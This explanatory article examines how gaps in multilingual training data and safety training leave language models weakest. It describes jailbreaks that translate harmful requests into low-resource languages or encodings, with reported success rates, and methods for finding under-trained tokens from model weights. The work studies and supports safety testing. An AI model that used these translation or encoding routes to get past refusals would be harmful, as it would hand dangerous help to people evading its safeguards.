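# Predicting where a language model's safety behavior is weakest from gaps in its training data

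## How training data and safety training shape a language model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, that contains a great deal of English and very little of most other languages. Developers then train the model further to refuse harmful requests and answer truthfully, and they do most of that training in English too. Researchers want to know whether a model's safety behavior fails where training text is scarce, and whether an outsider could find those gaps in advance.

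In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to put a request for instructions on building an explosive from household materials into Scots Gaelic, then sent it to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 replied in Scots Gaelic that this was possible and began to list materials. The request came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, 99% of which GPT-4 refused in English. The gap between languages has since narrowed, though *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that some of it remains in a smaller model.

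In 2023, anyone trying to predict the Scots Gaelic failure without running the test could see that the web holds little Scots Gaelic, but nobody outside OpenAI could see how much of it GPT-4 had trained on, or whether the company's safety training included any. A prediction based on scarcity alone would also have been wrong for another request in the same language, because GPT-4 declined, in Scots Gaelic and with an apology, to help develop an app for anonymous bullying. A sensible prediction therefore has to concern rates. It would state that a given model will refuse noticeably fewer harmful requests in Scots Gaelic than in English, without predicting the response to any single request.

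### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens using a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Developers usually build this vocabulary before training the model, by collecting the strings of characters that recur most often in a sample of text. A common string gets its own token, while a rare word is split into several. Most everyday English words are single tokens because English fills so much of the usual sample. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script, breaks into more pieces than English does.

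Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the token in the model's later calculations. These numbers usually start out random and acquire their meaning in pretraining, the first and longest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers, including the embeddings, in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

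What pretraining pushes down is the average penalty over the whole corpus, and it helps to split that average by language:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here w is a language's share of the training tokens, and L with the same subscript is the average penalty on text in that language. Halving the penalty from 4 to 2 in a language with 0.003% of the tokens would lower the overall average by 0.00006. The same improvement in a language with 40% of the tokens would lower it by 0.8, so training favors improvements in languages with more text.

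Developers can partly make up for a shortage of text in a small language by repeating the text they have, which gives it more weight in training. Languages also share much, including names, numerals and borrowed words, so some of what a model learns from Spanish carries over to Galician. But a token that seldom appears still gets few corrections to its embedding. In the extreme case, an under-trained token, which appeared rarely or never in the training text, ends up with an embedding that carries little information about how people use it.

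Pretraining does not separate harmful text from harmless text, so a freshly pretrained model will continue a passage about poison as readily as one about baking. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. Faruna (2026) describes the usual method in *LSR*. Developers first fine-tune the model on curated harmful and harmless examples, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to imitate their judgments, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies also hire people to attack the trained model, a practice known as red-teaming. Yong and colleagues describe how companies patch the weaknesses these attackers find with filters on inputs and outputs or with another round of training.

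Most of these steps need people who read the language. The methods depend on large annotated datasets and a long pipeline of human feedback, both of which Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, describe as limited or unavailable for many languages. A language can therefore have decent coverage in pretraining and almost none in safety training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, saying that models learn many languages in pretraining and that later safety training does not properly regulate this ability. Oppong and colleagues give an example in which a model from the French company Mistral complies with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

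### Where the text is, and where it is not

The best public data on the supply of training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web, which many model developers use. Common Crawl says its data has always leaned towards English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, lists each language's share of pages in an early 2026 crawl alongside its number of speakers. The last column below estimates page counts by applying those shares to the 2.16 billion pages Common Crawl reports for its October 2026 crawl.

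| Language | Speakers | Share of pages | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1.5 billion | 41.06% | 887 million |
| Thai | 70 million | 0.37% | 8 million |
| Tagalog | 80 million | 0.010% | 216,000 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% | 65,000 |

A language's resource level is the amount of digital text that exists in it. This depends on how much people publish in the language on open websites that a crawler can reach, and is only loosely related to the number of speakers. Tagalog has more speakers than Thai but about 1/37 as many pages, because, as Burkert and colleagues explain, the Philippine internet is largely in English. Icelandic, with some 370,000 speakers, has nearly four times Tagalog's share of pages.

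Researchers often sort languages by these shares. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a common scheme in which high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of pages, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. A language's label can vary, even within one paper. Bengali is medium-resource under that scheme, but the same paper lists it as low-resource among the languages of MultiJail, a multilingual safety test. Arabic is medium-resource by page share, at 0.65%, but Yong and colleagues counted it as high-resource under a taxonomy based partly on labeled data, and Burkert and colleagues put it in their top tier because the leading laboratories invest in it specifically.

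The percentages are also approximate. Common Crawl identifies each page's primary language with a program that recognizes 160 languages, so most of the world's languages have no row of their own. Burkert and colleagues think the program undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Pages also vary in length, and Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, warn against reading page shares as token counts. They also show that the choice of measure matters, since in July 2026 English had 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages but 49.6% of the websites in a separate survey. These problems don't change the broad picture, in which English and Kinyarwanda differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, but a small difference between two low-resource languages may be an artifact.

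Coverage of subjects within a language is also uneven. People publish news and blog posts but keep medical records and contracts private. Persian has collections of tens of billions of tokens, but Mortazavi and colleagues point out that clinical notes, contracts, private dialogue and regional usage can still be sparse. In smaller languages, a handful of publishers may supply much of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual training corpus, to state media. The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, because a much larger volume of state output is mixed with far more writing from other sources. A model could therefore train on a fair number of Uyghur pages but few independent accounts of any political subject.

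Training data can also have gaps in time. *Infini-News* (2026) charts ten years of news articles from Common Crawl month by month. After 2017, the biggest languages have a fairly steady supply of millions of articles a month. The low-resource languages it plots have four to six orders of magnitude fewer, and their articles arrive in bursts. In some months the crawler finds one eligible publisher, and in others it finds none. An event that falls in an empty month may be missing from that language's news data, even if the language is well covered over the decade as a whole.

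### Three behaviors that can fail

Refusal is the most visible safety behavior. In 2025, linguists at Respond Crisis Translation, an organization that provides interpreters and translators to refugees, evaluated several models together with the nonprofit Taraaz. One scenario in the organization's *Lost in AI mistranslation* concerns an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who cannot see a doctor and receives a list of herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes withheld the list, pointed out how serious the symptoms were and urged professional care. It never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. A model can also fail by declining a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that declined everything in Pashto would look perfectly safe on harmful requests, so a refusal rate (the share of requests a model declines)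 means little unless it is given separately for harmful and harmless requests.

The second behavior is honesty, which here means that a model does not present falsehoods as fact. Such falsehoods are called hallucinations. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in Hausa, a major West African language, in which a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A user with no malicious intent, asking an ordinary question that the model had no reason to refuse, would have received a dangerous answer.

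Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that claims 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers about Rwandan local history but gets only sixty right is badly overconfident, and a reader who relies on its confidence to decide what to check will check too little. A Gemini-based automated judge showed a similar problem in the refugee evaluations, where it assessed the same answers as the linguists. The linguists often chose "unsure" when rating fairness, but the judge never did in 655 evaluations, even though Respond Crisis Translation reports that it credited several answers with safety disclaimers they did not contain.

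### Distribution shift, and how to score a prediction

All three failures can arise from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a program might learn to identify ripe tomatoes by their redness in photographs taken in daylight. Under the pink lamps of a greenhouse, every tomato looks red, so the rule no longer works. Language models are trained in stages, so a description of the shift has to specify which stage it refers to. A harmful request in Swahili may be fairly ordinary relative to the pretraining data but very different from anything in the safety training data.

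AUC ("area under the curve") is a common score for predictions of where such failures will occur. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a predictor that uses only web shares gives languages A, B, C, D and E risk scores of 9, 4, 6, 3 and 1, and the model then fails in A and B but behaves well in the other three. Of the six possible pairs of a failing language and a sound one, the predictor ranks the failing language higher in all except B against C, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

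AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by a hundred would leave it unchanged, so a developer cannot tell from a high AUC whether the model will refuse 90% of harmful requests in language A or 40%. AUC can also change a lot in small samples. The same predictor would have scored a perfect 1 if B and C had swapped places.

Prediction matters partly because testing everything is not feasible. The world has roughly 7,000 languages. The taxonomy used by Yong and colleagues classes close to 94% of them as low-resource, and those languages have about 1.2 billion speakers. Testing all 7,000 languages on just fifty subjects would mean covering 350,000 combinations. Developers deploy models in a hundred languages or more, but safety tests cover far fewer. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which every public safety test set included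 English and only two were bilingual, in English and Chinese. Newer sets cover more languages, but Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets from 2019 to 2026 in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and still describe the field's tests as largely designed for English-dominant settings.

Good tests take a long time to make. For M-GATE's grammar items alone, Burkert and colleagues needed three professional linguists per language, each checking the others' work, to produce a hundred sentences. They left out Kurdish because it has two competing standards, two writing systems and no single authority on what is correct. Speakers of such languages use the same models as everyone else, and a forecast of where those models are likely to fail would at least help the few qualified testers decide which languages and subjects to test first.

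## Why a model can understand a request it was never taught to refuse

Pretraining coverage mostly determines whether a model can understand and answer a request, while safety-training coverage mostly determines whether it has learned to refuse requests of that kind. Each type of coverage can be extensive or sparse, which gives four combinations with different risks.

English is well covered in both pretraining and safety training. In 2023, Chinese was probably well covered in pretraining but poorly covered in safety training. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found more unsafe answers outside English in all four models it tested, and gives an example of a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Chinese. Most of the world's languages are poorly covered in both stages. One of them is Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal. It had some of the weakest results in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness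 Report* (2026), which compared models' performance with the amount of data in each African language.

The remaining combination, little pretraining data but plenty of safety data, is rare outside research because few developers would prepare safety data for a language that barely appears in their model's pretraining data. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) created this combination by translating English safety data into nine other languages, including Kamba, a Kenyan language with very little text online, and training a mostly English model on all ten versions.

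### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the idea of "mismatched generalization", in which an input lies outside a model's safety training data but within the range of its pretraining text. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model picks up many abilities that safety training never covers. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model can follow the instruction but has not learned to refuse it in that form.

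A clear example is a common computer encoding that turns ordinary text into an unreadable string of characters. Large models learn to read it in pretraining, but safety training probably contains no harmful requests written that way. One experiment used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of them in plain English and to 34% when both the request and the answer were encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to 3% either way. But it refused only 6% of the encoded requests, and most of its other replies to them were off topic or showed that it could not read the input. Its low rate of harmful answers to encoded requests therefore came from incompetence, and a more capable model with the same safety training could have been more dangerous.

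Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem, because safety training must also cover every new ability. They argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. But they had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence about what safety training had missed is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends their account by grouping failures by the domains of language that each training stage covered.

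### From scarce text to unsafe answers

A low-resource language differs from an encoding that the model reads well, because scarce pretraining text can weaken the model's understanding as well as its refusals. Predicting unsafe answers from scarce text therefore takes a longer argument:

1. An outsider can infer where a model's coverage is thin.
2. Safety training carries over less well to languages with thin pretraining coverage.
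3. The model still understands those languages well enough to give harmful answers.
4. Unsafe answers therefore cluster where coverage is thin.

It is hard to infer which languages a model's safety training covers because the public evidence, such as a language's share of the web, mostly concerns pretraining. Shen and colleagues point out that even Meta, which released its Llama 2 models for anyone to download, did not disclose the languages in the models' safety data. If a developer hired a hundred Swahili speakers to write refusals, Swahili's share of the web would stay the same, and a prediction based on that share would be out of date.

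*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) directly challenges the claim that safety training carries over poorly to other languages. Its experiment fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on safety data in several languages, then tested it in one language left out of that data (Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali). Concentrating the training on parts of the model that several languages share extended safe behavior to languages with no safety data in that round. But all five languages have far more text online than Kamba, so safety training may still carry over poorly to the languages with the least pretraining text.

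A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may not be competent enough to carry it out. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful requests in English with the same kinds of request in six African languages. Averaged over 16 models, the refusal rate fell from 78% to 63%, but harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Most of the lost refusals became answers that neither refused nor did what the request asked, which rose from 6% to 20%. Models differed widely, with harmful answers rising in ten and falling in six. They rose from 14% to 33% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell from 23% to 9% for xAI's Grok 4.

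Unsafe answers are also common where coverage is greatest. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, a role-play prompt in plain English, copied from a website that collected such prompts, got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the 32 requests. They attribute failures like this to "competing objectives", in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. Even a perfect map of thin coverage would not have revealed this weakness. Coverage can at best predict the additional failures that appear when the same request is moved to a less familiar language or subject.

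### Why the worst case can lie in the middle

Even when thin coverage does cause failures, less text does not always mean more danger. A harmful request succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse and is also competent enough to give a useful answer:

chance of a useful harmful answer = competence × chance of not refusing

The values below are invented, but they show how the two factors can pull in opposite directions.

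| Pretraining coverage | Competence | Chance of not refusing | Chance of a useful harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Thin | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

From thick to middling coverage, competence falls by about a fifth while the chance of not refusing grows elevenfold, so the risk rises steeply. From middling to thin coverage, competence falls by four fifths, but the chance of not refusing is already above a half and cannot even double, so the risk falls. The model gives a third as many harmful answers that are useful in the thinly covered language as in the middle one, but a tester who looked only at refusals would call the thinly covered language the most dangerous. A developer who added ordinary text in that language, without any safety data, could triple the risk by moving the language into the middle row.

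Strictly, "competence" in this formula means competence on the requests the model does not refuse. Researchers usually measure competence on harmless questions, which can overstate it. Suppose a model with middling coverage receives 100 harmful requests, understands 75 and refuses 45. If it understood all 45 of the requests it refused, it gives only 30 useful harmful answers. Multiplying the 75% it understands by the 55% it does not refuse would give about 41.

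Two versions of Grok may show the same effect. On 343 harmful requests in Amharic, grounded in African settings, off-target answers fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3. Refusals rose from 37% to 54%, but harmful answers also rose, from 13% to 18%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that better comprehension turned some of the off-target answers into harmful ones. However, the increase in harmful answers is small, and part of it may be labeling error, because the automated judge's labels matched those of native speakers on only 57% of a sample in Amharic.

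### Harmful and irrelevant answers in 18 languages

Much of the argument about pretraining and safety comes from experiments by Shen and colleagues. They translated harmful requests from AdvBench into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. They then used GPT-4 to label each answer as harmful, as a harmless refusal, or as irrelevant to the request.

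The paper's "following rate" is the share of all answers that are relevant, whether harmful or not, and its "harmful rate" is the share of those relevant answers that are harmful. In the high-resource languages, which included Chinese, Russian and Turkish, the harmful rate was at most 2% and the following rate at least 98%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, and the following rate from 65% in Kamba to 82% in Armenian. The paper's summary gives a harmful rate of 35% and a following rate of 80% for the low-resource languages, but the averages of its table are 30% and 74%.

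Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answers that are harmful. This share averages about 22% across the low-resource languages, with 27% in Igbo and 18% in Kamba. Kamba had the lowest following rate, and the model's failure to understand requests seems to have prevented some harm there. Translation errors may have caused some of the irrelevant answers, since the same program translated in both directions and no human evaluators checked the results.

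To find out where the gap came from, the team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which they could train themselves. They translated Anthropic's English dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They trained the model on the English original and the translations together, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning using a reward model. They also tested the chat version of Llama 2, which had Meta's safety training.

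| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Before safety training, the rate of harmful responses was nearly the same in high-resource and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning then lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones, although the training data had the same content in every language. Meta's training lowered it by 42 and 23 points, respectively. The paper's reported gains for the high-resource languages are three points larger than its before-and-after rates imply. Fine-tuning on a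 single low-resource language helped neither group.

If harmful answers are again counted as a share of all answers, however, Meta's chat version produced them about 32% of the time in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones. The low-resource rate was lower because the model so often misunderstood requests in those languages. GPT-4 understood the low-resource languages much better, and its answers in them were more often harmful by either count.

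Reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model worse in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so Shen and colleagues examined the reward model used in that training. Given a better and a worse answer to the same request, the reward model picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where chance is 50%. A reward model that can't distinguish a refusal from harmful instructions in Igbo gives the training no useful direction. Shen and colleagues think this happens because the underlying model was pretrained on too little text in low-resource languages.

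### Is pretraining the bottleneck?

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) generalize this explanation in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper that draws on a review of 207 studies. They argue that a "pre-training bottleneck" limits what any later safety training can achieve in low-resource languages. They point out that Llama 2 had no real gap before safety training and a large one afterwards, and that reward models in low-resource languages are only 49% to 50% accurate. If the reward model is no better than chance, they argue, more computing power and reinforcement learning will only optimize the wrong thing.

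The accuracy figure comes from one reward model in five languages. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that it rests mainly on Shen's paper and needs replication, but they also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) as support. That benchmark tests reward models in 23 languages, none of which is among the five where Shen's team found accuracy no better than chance. Average accuracy by language ranges from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Reward models tend to score higher in languages with more data, which partly supports the claim, but the benchmark does not show accuracy falling to chance.

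A reward model can rank answers well and still treat languages unequally. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models the same requests and answers in 23 languages. The models often picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but they gave the same content higher scores in lower-resource languages. The correlation between a language's average score and its share of the web text in Common Crawl was −0.81. With the same cut-off for both languages, one reward model accepted 23% of the answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. A filter built on that model would let more harmful text through in Ukrainian, even though the model ranks pairs well in both languages.

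Lucas and colleagues also misstate some of their evidence. They compare a harmful rate of 35% in low-resource languages with 1% "in English", but English was not among the 18 languages in the GPT-4 test. They cite Shen's 2024 paper for GPT-5 producing ethnic slurs in Javanese and declining a student's question about the 1965–66 mass killings in Indonesia, but that paper tested GPT-4 and Llama 2, and it compared languages using only harmful requests.

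Their proposed remedy raises a larger problem for the argument. They recommend "safety context distillation" during pretraining, which they say reduces harm by 78% to 89% across languages. But the paper they cite is about Aya, a multilingual model described in the title as "instruction finetuned", and fine-tuning comes after pretraining. If the reduction came from fine-tuning, it would be evidence that safety training can work in low-resource languages after all.

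A new experiment by Lucas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested 20 classifiers that detect harmful content on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, accuracy was 82.8% for standard American English and averaged 67.1% for the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the average gap to 0.2 points or less. The classifiers still missed more harmful content for speakers of six dialects, by 5.6 to 6.4 points, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to pretraining. Even so, suitable safety data removed most of the gap. However, English dialects share most of their vocabulary and grammar with standard English, which training data covers best, so the experiment cannot show what would happen in Kamba.

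Poor translation could also explain Shen's results. A clumsy translation into Igbo can blur the difference between a good answer and a bad one, and a reward model trained on it would then appear to perform badly regardless of its pretraining. Gureja and colleagues found that a better translator raised reward-model accuracy by 1 to 3 points, which is too little to explain a 14-point gap, although the effect could be larger in languages that translation programs handle badly. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues blame both uneven pretraining and a lack of safety data from native speakers. They also describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

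### How to tell the two causes apart

The most direct test would keep the pretrained model fixed and add only Igbo safety data, written by native speakers and equal in amount and quality to the model's English safety data. If the model then refused harmful requests equally often in both languages, without refusing more harmless ones, the original problem was missing safety data. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) includes a partial version of this test, in which the pretrained models stay the same but the safety data comes only from high-resource languages. The share of harmful requests that still succeeded ranged from 7% to 43% across three models on one of its measures, so a lack of local safety data seems to matter much more for some models than for others. The models also had different safety training beforehand, which may explain part of the range.

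The reverse test would hold the safety data fixed and change the amount of pretraining text. Shen and colleagues tried something close to this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. The extra text may have helped the model in general, but the result gives little reason to think it repaired a weakness specific to low-resource languages.

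Lucas and colleagues name three findings that would refute their claim. The first is that a reward model trained only on high-resource data does equally well on the low-resource languages of M-RewardBench, though this would be little evidence about Kamba or Igbo, which the benchmark omits. The second is that reinforcement learning matches safety context distillation without any change to pretraining, a comparison that makes sense only if the distillation is part of pretraining. The third is that changing the tokenizer closes the accuracy gap by itself. *Relic* (2025) tries to improve reward models in low-resource Indian languages by placing a few examples in the prompt, which suggests a further test. If a few examples brought a reward model up to its high-resource accuracy, pretraining must already have taught it most of what it needed to know about the language.

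The cause of weak safety behavior in a language affects how long the language's share of the web can predict it. If thin pretraining coverage limits safety training, web share should remain a fair predictor until developers find much more text. If the main problem is missing safety data, web share predicts weakness only because developers have neglected the languages that are scarce online, and a single round of new safety training could make the prediction wrong.

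## Signs of thin coverage in a model's tokens and weights

Developers choose and filter their training text differently, so a model's own files offer more specific evidence of its coverage than a language's share of the web does. Developers of open models publish the tokenizer and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Many companies publish the tokenizer even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what their queries will cost. Researchers can use these files to find tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data and to estimate which languages the tokenizer was trained on.

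### How a token can miss its training

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Merging "t" with "h", and then "th" with "e", gives a token for "the". The finished tokenizer is an ordered list of these merges.

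Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a smaller dataset than the one the model later trains on. A string can be common in the first dataset and missing from the second, which leaves it with a token that almost never appears in the model's training data. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) drew wide attention to such tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, where they reported a set of strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave bizarrely. GPT reliably insulted Watkins in response to some of them. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they explain that they first noticed the tokens because the tokens' embeddings were the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary.

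Commenters on the original post offered a likely explanation. Members of a Reddit forum devoted to counting had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments containing only a number. Their usernames appeared often enough to become tokens, but developers filtered out such comments before training the model. By mid-February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the strings still caused trouble in its developer playground.

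*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes other ways a vocabulary can end up with tokens that rarely appear in training. Byte-pair encoding keeps every intermediate piece, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" as well as the full username " TheNitromeFan", and the piece goes unused whenever the full name appears. A single odd document can also create tokens. StarCoder2, a family of coding models, has a token "Ostschwizertütsch", which Land and Bartolo traced to one file of Wordle solutions sorted by Swiss German dialect.

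Reusing another model's tokenizer is even riskier. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" passed their test in GPT-2 but failed it in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models that reused GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo's method first sets aside tokens that the tokenizer can never produce from ordinary text and tokens that hold only part of a character. It then uses the model's weights to compute an indicator for each remaining token, and checks the most suspicious ones by prompting the model.

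Which indicator to use depends on how the model stores its embeddings. A model uses an input embedding to represent each token it reads and an output embedding to score that token as a possible next token. Some models use the same numbers for both, which is called tied embeddings.

Output embeddings reveal unused tokens because of how training corrects mistakes. At every step, the procedure lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. A token that never comes next gets only these downward corrections, and so does every other unused token, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. To find that direction, Land and Bartolo take a reference set of n tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders reserved for future use, and average their output embeddings:

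u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

They then measure how far the output embedding e of any other token points away from u, using the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Here e · u is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖e‖ is the length, or norm, of e, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and u were (1, 0), a token at (0.9, 0.1) would have a distance of about 0.006 and look unused, while a token at (0.2, 1) would have a distance of about 0.80 and look normal.

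If the embeddings are not tied, the norm of the input embedding is a simpler indicator. Prediction errors change an input embedding only when its token appears in the training text. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If decay removed one part in 10,000 per step and nothing else changed the embedding, less than 1% of its original length would remain after 50,000 steps. Without decay, an unused token's embedding would stay at its starting value, which is typically small. A very short input embedding therefore suggests an unused token, and finding one requires no reference set.

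In the last step, Land and Bartolo prompt the model to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that look most under-trained. One prompt describes a device that copies its input exactly, shows it copying the token many times, and leaves the final copy for the model to fill in. They count a token as confirmed as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on all three such prompts.

In OLMo, an open model whose training token counts were available, the indicators correlated strongly with how often a token appeared in training, from unused tokens up to the most common ones. Testing the entire vocabulary confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, and testing only the 2% ranked highest by the indicators found 175 of them. The table gives results for some of the other models, and its count for OLMo comes from a slightly different choice of indicator.

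| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as the tokenizer, which probably explains much of the difference between them. In Qwen, more than four fifths of the tested tokens failed, so many more that would fail probably lie just outside the top 2%. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, yet the smaller one has about four times as many confirmed tokens. It may have learned less about those tokens or be worse at copying unfamiliar strings, and the repetition test doesn't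 distinguish between these explanations.

Outsiders can test suspected under-trained tokens on a closed model without access to its weights. Land and Bartolo asked several models to reformat a list of strings without changing any of them. For GPT-4, they found candidate strings in open models that use the same tokenizer. All the OpenAI models they tested from before GPT-4o failed to handle many of these strings. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with other evidence that Mistral built it from a Llama 2 model.

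### Very short and very long embeddings in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025 with open weights, show where embedding norms are informative and where they are not. They share a tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-5. About 936 of those tokens have input embedding norms near 2, while the norm for " code" is above 240. The low-norm tokens are reserved placeholders, 13 single bytes and one garbled byte sequence, all of which would be rare or absent in ordinary text.

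Weight decay is an obvious explanation for the short embeddings, but critics pointed out that it assumes OpenAI applied decay to the embeddings and kept the input and output embeddings separate. Many other things also affect an embedding's norm, and only controlled training runs could separate their effects.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, supplies figures that settle the question of separate embeddings. The paper breaks the table of output embeddings into its main directions and scores each token by how strongly it takes part in them:

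score = S₁|U₁| + S₂|U₂| + … + S_d|U_d|

S is the strength of a direction across the whole vocabulary, and U is the token's share in that direction. This score is always at least the norm of the token's output embedding. The average score in gpt-oss-120B is 9.95, so its output embeddings have an average norm of at most about 10. Input embeddings with norms above 200 cannot come from the same table.

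The tokens with short embeddings probably never appeared in the model's training data, whether or not OpenAI used weight decay. Unused embeddings shrink with weight decay and stay at their small starting values without it.

Nobody has established why some token embeddings are so long. Among tokens outside the basic English character set, those with the highest norms, around 200, include fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and names of Chinese gambling and adult websites. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 produced a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India, so it had evidently learned something about the meaning but could not reproduce the word. GPT-5 and gpt-oss also had four attempts each to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms. They recognized some every time and others never, so a high norm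 does not show whether a token is well trained.

In Miyashita's analysis, the same sort of Chinese lottery phrases appear near the bottom in the output embeddings, with scores of about 0.87. A search only for short input embeddings would miss tokens that stand out in the output embeddings.

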